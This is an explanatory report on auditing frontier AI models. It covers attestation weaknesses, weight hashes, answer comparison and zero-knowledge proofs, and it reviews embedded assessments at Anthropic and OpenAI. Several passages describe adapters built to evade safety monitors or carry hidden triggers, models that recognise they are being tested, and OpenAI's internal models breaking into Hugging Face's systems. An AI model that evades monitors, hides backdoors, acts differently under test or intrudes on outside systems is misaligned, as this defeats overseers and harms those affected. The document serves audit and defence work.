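The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it creates a problem for auditors. Intel and AMD assume that whoever runs the data centre will protect the machines, while an audit uses an enclave because the two sides don't fully trust that operator. How much danger this creates depends on where the machine is.

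| Location of the enclave | Who can reach the hardware | What an attack could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's building | Developer's staff | The auditor's prompts and probes; the developer could also fake the attestation |
| Auditor's building | Auditor's staff, or an intruder | The weights |
| Independent data centre | The host's staff, or a government that compels them | Both |

Developers will probably insist on the first arrangement for their best models, because losing the weights would be much worse than losing a test. The auditor then needs some control over the room. Both sides could inspect the server together, seal it, and film it throughout the audit.

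They could also record the identities of the chips in that server and refuse to send secrets to any others. Chuang and colleagues recommend either such a list or a check that the machine is in a secure location, and say that some operators of enclave services are already adopting both. Checking only the software doesn't show where the server is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a particular connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none stopped an attacker from showing a user a genuine enclave's report while redirecting the user's data to a different machine.

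### Computing on encrypted data

Some methods don't require trusted chips. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the auditor could send encrypted prompts and receive answers that only the auditor can decrypt. Secure multi-party computation divides the secrets among several computers, none of which holds enough to reconstruct them. An interposer couldn't read the secret under either method, because the memory never holds it in readable form.

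Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are both too slow for large models. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that homomorphic encryption is still impractical for them by several orders of magnitude, and that multi-party computation has similar problems and also requires the computers to exchange many messages. A slowdown of 1,000 times would turn a one-hour evaluation into one of almost six weeks, whereas an enclave would add about three minutes. Giving up some secrecy for speed can also expose the weights, which Li and colleagues recovered from encrypted systems that had made this trade.

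Bicakci suggests running the model in an enclave and using encrypted computation only for small steps, such as adding up scores. A simple probe is small enough for this, because it needs only multiplication and addition. If E stands for encryption, a server that knows the activation h can compute

E(s) = h₁E(p₁) + h₂E(p₂) + … + h_dE(p_d) + E(b)

without learning the coefficients p or the score s. For a model of width 4,096, that is 4,096 multiplications per score, compared with billions for the model itself. An auditor could use this to monitor a model on the developer's ordinary servers without showing the developer what the probe looks for. But the developer would also be unable to check the coefficients, so it would still have to limit how many scores the auditor receives for each prompt.

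## How can an auditor check that the inspected model is the one in use?

An enclave can run an auditor's probe correctly but on the wrong model. Suppose the test-awareness audit finds in March that the model rarely represents "this is a test" and that steering doesn't make it more deceptive. That result helps customers in April only if they are still using the model that was audited.

### How the two models can differ

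The developer could load an earlier checkpoint for the audit, show the auditor the right model and fine-tune it afterwards, or change the system prompt or safety filters around it. It might also quantise the weights, which means storing each one in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. This rounds the weights, so some answers change. The developer could also leave the model unchanged but alter the activations that the interface returns.

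*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists further substitutions, including skipped layers, a shortened context, less reasoning and cached answers to similar requests. All of them save the provider money, so customers mostly worry about getting a worse model than they paid for. In an audit, the developer might give the auditor the full model with a large reasoning budget and serve everyone else the cheaper version.

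Many differences between the inspected model and the one in use have innocent causes. An engineer can load the wrong file, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose sampling settings, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them. The auditor therefore needs to find out whether anything changed and, if so, what.

Altered activations are especially hard to notice because the auditor has nothing to compare them with. Steering offers a partial check. If the server returns activations from one model but generates answers with another, steering with a direction found in those activations will probably have little effect on the answers. But this wouldn't catch a server that used the right model and only deleted the test signal from the activations it returned.

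### Publishing a fingerprint of the weights

A developer can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights. Suppose a toy model has four weights, 12, 7, 31 and 5, and a toy hash multiplies them by 3, 5, 7 and 11, adds the results and keeps the last two digits:

12 × 3 + 7 × 5 + 31 × 7 + 5 × 11 = 343, so the hash is 43

The developer publishes the hash, 43, on the day of the audit. If later training changes a weight from 7 to 8, the total becomes 348 and the hash becomes 48. Anyone who compares the two hashes can then see that the model has changed.

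This toy hash is easy to cheat because other weights, such as 17, 4, 31 and 5, also give 43. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The developer should also mix in a secret random number before hashing anything short, such as a system prompt. Otherwise, someone could guess the text, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

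The auditor can't compute the hash of the weights because they never have the file. An enclave can compute it while loading the weights and include it in its signed report, so the auditor can check that it matches the published hash. This doesn't show that customers use the same model, because the developer could pass the audit with the model that matches the hash and serve a different one.

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) contrasts AI models with proprietary operating systems, whose components have hashes that outsiders can check. When a lab publishes safety results for a new model, outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that the published transcript is complete.

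A hash also doesn't show how large a change was, since altering one weight changes the hash as completely as altering all of them. A quantised copy has a different hash from the original, so the developer would have to publish a hash for every version it serves. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters. Song's design commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together.

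### Comparing answers

The simplest check is to compare the audited model's answers with those of the public service. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. In a common version, the auditor sends the same prompts to both systems and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then pools the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets. If the random sets almost never differ as much as the original ones, the systems are probably not the same. The auditor can collect the audited model's answers through the audit interface, so they don't need the weights.

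*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives error rates for a test that uses 80 samples:

| What changed | How often the test flagged it |
|---|---|
| A different base model | 78% |
| Reasoning effort, from minimum to high | 61% |
| A small change in sampling temperature | 8% |

The test missed more than a fifth of the substitutions. A customer who only wants the right model would consider the 61 percent false alarms, but a safety auditor would want to know about them, because a model may behave differently when it reasons for longer. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest developer two or three times a year.

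Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a service answers 5 percent of requests with another model, 80 samples will contain only about four of that model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this tactic and a second one, in which providers recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. An auditor can make the second tactic harder by asking ordinary-looking questions from accounts the developer can't link to the auditor.

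*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify that a service faithfully serves the claimed model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. This is a serious limit for safety audits because a later fine-tune could add a backdoor that a comparison of thousands of ordinary answers would miss.

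### Running a sample again

Recomputation, which can expose weights hidden in answers, can also expose a substituted model. The auditor collects answers as an ordinary customer and has a trusted machine rerun a random sample of them on the committed model. If a fraction q of all answers came from another model and the auditor rechecks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

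If a different model produces 1 percent of the answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it produces 0.1 percent, the auditor needs about 3,000 answers for the same chance. Checking each answer takes roughly one extra run of the model, so for a service that handles a million requests a day, 3,000 checks would add about 0.3 percent to one day's computing.

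The formula assumes every comparison is correct, but honest runs don't always match. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on their software and on how many requests they handle together, as Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026). The resulting differences can change a token, which changes everything after it. The work on hidden data in model answers found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers. The comparison therefore needs some tolerance, and a lightly quantised model or a small fine-tune may fall within it.

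Recomputation also requires the weights, the full prompt including any hidden part, and the random starting value for sampling. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have these. An enclave could hold them for the auditor, provided the developer fixes the starting values before learning which answers the auditor will check. Otherwise, the developer could search for a value that makes a substituted answer look genuine.

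In a method that needs less computation, the service commits to all the intermediate numbers in a run and then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole computation, needed 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. But each lightweight proof contains some of the model's weights, so every check would leak a little more of a closed model.

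### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a committed model produced an answer without revealing the model. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose someone claims to have multiplied two matrices:

A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), AB = (19, 22; 43, 50)

where the semicolon separates the rows. To check this, pick a random list r, say (2, 1). Multiplying r by B gives (16, 22), and multiplying that by A gives (60, 136). Multiplying r by the claimed answer should give the same two numbers, and it does. If the last entry were 51 instead of 50, the result would be (60, 137), which exposes the error. For matrices of width 4,096, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications and this check takes about 50 million. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks and mask the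 numbers to hide the weights.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to auditing in a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor then sends a function to run on the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it ran the function on the same files it hashed. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether someone poisoned the training data before the developer published the hashes.

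ZkAudit's design could also guard against altered activations. If the auditor's function runs the model on a prompt, reads the activations h at layer 40 and computes the probe score p · h + b, the proof covers every step, so the server can't delete the test signal undetected.

In 2024, proving a model's computation was far too slow for the largest models, but it is now much faster. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, reported producing proofs up to six times faster than a general-purpose system. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proved training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The largest model proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, the system used to prove it.

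| System | Largest model | Proving time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 0.26 seconds | Yes |
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | No |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400 billion | 0.009 seconds | Yes |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci judged such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

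FlashProve's overhead is still about 72 times the processor time of running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

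At those rates, one H100 could prove 2,000 requests of that length in a little over five hours, and an ordinary server could check them in about nine and a half. That is practical for an audit but not for every customer conversation. The proofs would total about 38 gigabytes, far more than a limit of one megabyte a day would allow. They reveal nothing about the weights if the software works as intended, but an intruder could disguise stolen weights as proofs. The developer might therefore prefer to run the checker inside an enclave and release only its verdicts.

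Solberg, who built the competing Sable, explains that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model rates highest after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short. Sable checks all of these, but its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. An audit of 2,000 prompts would produce a tenth of that number.

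Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its answers. FlashProve's version ranked a different token first than the 16-bit model did at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. For Sable the figure was 13.7 percent. For the proof to show that the inspected model is the one in use, the developer would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and the auditor would have to test that same version.

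Song's FlashProve-Next checks random pieces of an ordinary run, but under its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the computation or half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters has taken 450 seconds.

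The auditor should also collect answers through ordinary accounts and request the proofs afterwards. If the developer knows in advance which requests need a proof, it can send only those to the committed model.

### Audits that rely on attestation

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside an enclave. Outsiders can use the signed report to confirm which model was tested and under what conditions. They don't have to trust the auditor's staff or computers, though they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as with any enclave.

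To cover the model in use, the developer would also have to serve customers from enclaves and let outsiders compare the weight hashes in the two sets of reports. This would require little extra computation, but Song notes that this kind of attestation isn't available on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer with physical access to its own servers may also be able to forge the reports.

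*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits, and sampling or enclaves for services that answer many requests. The methods also work well together. A developer could attest all its servers and prove a small random sample of their answers. If it forged an attestation, it would still have to produce proofs for answers from the wrong model.

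### Certifying one property of a hidden update

A proof can certify a single fact about a change to a model instead of identifying the whole model. Dahlem and Vieira (2026) do this in *ServeGuard* for adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tune an existing model. They consider a safety monitor that reads only some directions in the model's activations. An adapter that responds to the other directions could carry a signal that the monitor can't detect.

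Suppose an activation has three numbers and the monitor M reads only the first two. An adapter that computes 2h₁ − h₂ uses nothing the monitor can't see. One that computes 2h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃ also responds to the hidden third number. In general, the part A of the adapter that reads activations is safe in this sense if

A = C M

for some matrix C. The publisher trains the adapter in this form and proves the equation without revealing A or C, using ten random vectors in much the same way as the matrix check above. For one layer of GPT-2, making the proof took 48 seconds and checking it took about a third of a second.

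Dahlem and Vieira chose this approach because looking for the hidden channel in the weights didn't work. The monitor they studied on GPT-2 could not detect anything in 640 of 768 directions. An honestly trained adapter had 88 percent of its strength in those directions and a random one had 91 percent, so heavy use of them did not indicate a backdoor. They also cite proofs that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights alone.

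The certificate covers a narrow property. Dahlem and Vieira built an adapter that passed every check but had an effect seven times larger when a trigger phrase appeared, because it responded to the trigger through directions the monitor could observe. ServeGuard also requires a public base model, so it wouldn't currently work on a closed one, and it doesn't prove that a server is running the certified adapter. The negative result may matter more to auditors than the certificate. Even the adapter, which contains the entire difference between two versions of a model, was not enough to tell an honest change from a malicious one. An auditor who sees a new weight hash should therefore repeat the tests rather than accept an update because it looks small.

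### When should an audit result lapse?

*AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible and commercially useful, partly because it would help developers detect tampering by insiders. Users could also see when they are using a modified version, for which the evaluation results are "no longer valid". But if every modification invalidated the results, some models would never have a valid audit. If a developer updates its model every week and an audit takes 20 business days, the model will have changed about four times before the audit ends.

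A more practical rule would link each result to the published hashes and base the amount of retesting on what changed. The table is a proposal for such a rule.

| Event | Effect on the result | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A hash doesn't match or a proof fails | Suspend it immediately | Identity checks, once the developer has explained the mismatch |
| Fine-tuning or quantisation | Provisional for a few days | All stored tests, with a full audit if any result moves clearly |
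| New system prompt or filter | Findings about the deployed system lapse | Behaviour tests and probes with the new configuration |
| New base model | Lapses completely | The full audit |
| New tools or a larger reasoning budget | Findings about dangerous abilities lapse | Ability tests under the new conditions |
| A new way to bypass safeguards or draw out abilities | Affected findings lapse, even if the model is the same | Tests that use the new method |

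The server can run stored tests on each update without waiting for the auditor, which makes weekly checks realistic. It should also train a new probe each time, because an update can move the test signal to a different direction. The old probe can then fail even though the model still recognises when it is being tested. In the illustrative audit, a fall in accuracy from 93 to 88 percent on 400 held-out prompts would be larger than chance usually produces and would justify a closer look.

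The auditor needs to compare each update with the last fully audited version, not with the previous week's. If the rate of deception rose by half a percentage point a week, each weekly change might look too small to cause alarm, but the total increase after 20 weeks would be ten points. The developer would also learn to pass any test it saw often enough, so the auditor should keep some prompts secret and regularly replace others.

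Every result should also expire, perhaps after six months, even if no hash changes. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. A model that passes this year can therefore fail next year without having changed, because auditors have developed better tests.

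## What happens when auditors work inside the company?

An auditor who works in the developer's offices can retest a model whenever it changes, without waiting for remote access to the new version. In an embedded assessment, outside auditors work within the developer's systems, usually on site and on a laptop the company provides. The weights stay on the developer's machines, protected by the same physical security and access controls that apply to employees. METR carried out the first such assessment at a leading AI company in March 2026. By November, Anthropic had a METR team in its offices and OpenAI had announced agreements with four organisations.

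An on-site auditor could run the test-awareness check with the developer's own research tools, such as Anthropic's Garçon system. The auditor could train a probe, steer the model, and ask an engineer about a strange result the same afternoon. Working on site doesn't guarantee access to activations, though. OpenAI's agreements mostly give assessors documents, transcripts, and models to question, and only one of the four agreements centres on what happens inside the model.

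### The case for going on site

The first argument for having auditors work inside the company in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, is security. A remote auditor needs login details that work over the internet, and stolen login details are one of the most common ways attackers break into an organisation. An attacker who stole login details for an interface to a model's internals might be able to steal weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. On site, the developer can require auditors to use its devices, escort them and keep the most sensitive work in a locked room.

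The auditor METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but losing a key to a closed model's activations would have been more serious.

Other fields already work this way. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office inside the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. American patent cases are an even closer parallel to auditing a model. The other side's reviewers read secret source code on the owner's secured computers, the owner logs every inspection, and nobody takes a copy away.

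Charnock and colleagues also argue that some risks depend on the company's live systems. A developer could build a replica for remote auditors, but they would struggle to confirm that it matched the original, which keeps changing. An on-site auditor could check which model is in use by watching the customer-facing servers load their weights and comparing the hash with that of the audited model. The developer would still own the servers and could try to deceive the auditor, but the auditor could read the logs and question the engineers.

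Access during training may reveal behavior that isn't visible in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of answers that mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one stage of training. They also cite Apollo Research's warning that a model can later stop showing such reasoning, in which case an auditor who sees only the final version would miss it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before any release, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

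Auditors who work inside the company can see material such as training data, the tasks used to reward the model, and records of what engineers changed when a problem appeared. This is a stronger reason to bring auditors in than access to checkpoints, which a developer can offer remotely in the same way as a finished model. Developers guard this material closely, but the risk comes mainly from someone copying it in bulk. An auditor can learn a lot by reading a random sample on a company laptop, without taking away a usable copy.

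### Seeing secrets that have nothing to do with the audit

A remote interface shows an auditor only what its builders connected to it. In the developer's office, the auditor may overhear a conversation about next year's model or see an unrelated project on a screen. Employees may also say more over lunch than they would in a formal interview, and may mention concerns they haven't raised with their managers. That candour helps the audit but makes it harder for the developer to control what the auditor learns.

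Limits on outgoing data do little to protect a short secret, such as an idea for cheaper training. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating assessors away from unrelated work, logging what they open, and screening any notes they take out, as secure research data centres do with results. They also suggest a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. American law already imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners before they can take paid work at a bank they supervised.

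Legal exposure is harder to manage. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An assessor's notes could likewise become evidence against the company that let the assessor in. Because embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing them, which puts more open companies at a disadvantage.

Auditors also give up privacy if they work on a company laptop that records their activity, because the developer can see their prompts, labels and failed attempts. Google's enclave trial, despite its weaknesses, gave evaluators much more privacy. An on-site team could combine the two approaches by running its secret prompts in an enclave and using its office access to check the machine and the code.

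### What the two sides have to settle

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions to settle before an assessment begins: what it covers, how assessors gather information, how long it lasts, when it happens, what terms govern it, what becomes public, and who hears about serious problems.

They recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring and permissions of the developer's internal AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should give a specific reason if it refuses a request for more. For the test-awareness check, assessors should have the access of a senior alignment researcher, who can normally run experiments on the model, rather than that of a risk manager who mainly reads reports.

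A fixed visit is easy to plan, but the assessors may run out of time just as they find something. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence. US nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each, and the largest American banks have examiners on site continuously. Inspectors who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they inspect, so the paper suggests rotating them or having an off-site colleague review their findings.

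If the developer decides when each assessment happens, it can invite assessors when it expects a good result. Surprise inspections, which food and drug factories already have, would prevent this, but they are hard to arrange at an AI company because new visitors need vetting, devices and supervision. A permanent team avoids most of this difficulty, since it can open an unplanned investigation at any time.

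Charnock and colleagues want assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months and to keep editorial control over them. The developer could remove sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it dislikes it. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication and disclose only that an assessment took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but readers could mistake the announcement for a good result. If a developer has such a clause and no report follows an announced assessment, readers should treat that as a warning.

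Serious findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for cases where the company fails to act. They accept that this will be hard to set up while developers can decline to be assessed.

### The first two visits

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours of METR finding it. The visit took about 15 working days, roughly half the time that the blue team in the sandbagging contest spent on five much simpler models, but it showed that a developer could let an outsider into sensitive systems and get something useful in return.

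The second visit followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices in July and August to find out why its models had behaved as they did. The two sides had planned two days on site, but OpenAI agreed to further visits when the investigators had questions about their early drafts, bringing the total to six days. The investigators also obtained a fuller set of transcripts after pointing out gaps in the first set.

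The investigators still could not query the model involved in the incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, both of which an auditor of model internals would consider basic. They could read what the model had written during the incident, but could not change its activations, or even its prompt, to test an explanation. Although they were on site, they therefore had less than black-box access to the model. There was also far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

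OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, except an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues praise the published report for describing its methods, its limits and the importance of what OpenAI removed. But the rule gave OpenAI very wide discretion, so the report's quality depended partly on how the company used it.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangements

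On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slowing the development of the most capable AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported its main commitment, which was to have independent evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, but Amodei allowed redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other companies' confidential information.

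OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes them: assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, while the company gets time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions.

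Anthropic has made several arrangements since its pledge. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and had opened early talks with Hugging Face.

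The October announcement requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. METR is well placed to meet that standard because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Accenture will find it harder to show that it is independent, because a joint programme on this scale gives both companies a reason to continue the relationship. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

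EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team uses company equipment and workspace. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Findings made inside the company are difficult for anyone else to repeat unless the team leaves its probes and prompts on Anthropic's servers.

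On 5 November, METR published its first results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

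The access revealed information that outsiders could not have learned from public documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

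METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts the company's judgement that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not have published that if Anthropic had been able to silence it. But Brinsa is right that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence behind it, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

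### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit research lab Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for all four, including a secure workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but the individual agreements differ a great deal.

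| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Staff | Six | Interpretability researchers, number unclear | Unclear | Number unclear; OpenAI approves each person |
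| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and internals | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints and training data | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
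| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses; main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Unclear | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo has made the largest time commitment so far. If all six people on its team work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days between them at OpenAI, compared with METR's 15 at Anthropic in March. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning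 would reveal it.

A single clear counterexample could refute any of the first three claims, but confirming them is much harder. Even if Apollo found no subversion in 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use, a million transcripts could still contain almost 1,000 cases. Apollo might also miss cases in the transcripts it reads, because a model that successfully subverts its developers would leave an ordinary-looking transcript. Activations could help Apollo detect such cases, and OpenAI has promised it the tools and computing power for independent tests. How much access those tests have to the model's internals will matter as much as the number of transcripts.

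In September, Apollo argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more modest standard for the November arrangement, which had "scoped rules of access". Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is important because it lets readers judge what a reassuring result could have missed.

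Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI gives the deepest technical access of these arrangements but promises the least public accountability. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse model internals during training, and its earlier probes for reward hacking give good reason to expect that they will find something. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier that reports chiefly to its client is not acting as an outside auditor.

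METR will choose its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected. That selection is less worrying than it might be, because the run is OpenAI's largest so far and not an obviously easy one. METR will also look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors missed. The checkpoints will be much more useful if METR can probe their internals as well as prompt them.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can question the models and read their raw reasoning, which is close to the lowest of the three access levels that evaluators proposed in January. They can also review internal tests, safety documents and many training transcripts, some of which belong at the highest level. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested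 and what OpenAI refused, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz welcomes all four agreements, which OpenAI was not forced to make, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, and did not mention the promise. Transluce's description of its terms strongly supports Mowshowitz's conclusion, at least for this first phase. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

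### Do the conditions weaken the assessors' independence?

OpenAI's terms for assessors have improved in some respects. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's earlier contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and kept the terms of the agreement confidential. In 2026, Apollo and Transluce were able to describe their terms in detail, and Apollo's agreement rules out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable.

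Redaction has a legitimate purpose. An on-site assessor learns how the company trains its models and where its defences are weak, and others could use either to do harm. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is also plausible, because it is difficult to give evidence about the speed of a company's research without revealing how the company does it. But the company under assessment decides what counts as sensitive, and readers can't check whether it does so honestly.

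How much a developer can reasonably redact depends on what the audit examined. The main results of a test-awareness check are a few percentages that would help a competitor very little, so a developer should need a strong reason to remove them. The developer could more easily justify withholding the location of the signal or the training example that caused it.

A better rule would give the decision to someone else, such as an independent reviewer who reads both versions of the report and states whether each redaction fits a category the two sides agreed on in advance. Transluce's agreement partly meets this standard, because the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints about redactions there. The committee can act on the findings, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public will not see the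 full report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. One of the best arguments for working on site is that developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Transluce will examine at least one such model but say nothing publicly about it. OpenAI's earlier contracts similarly treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A developer may not want to reveal how capable its next model is, but it could keep that secret and still let auditors report, for example, that an internal model deceived its testers more often than the public one.

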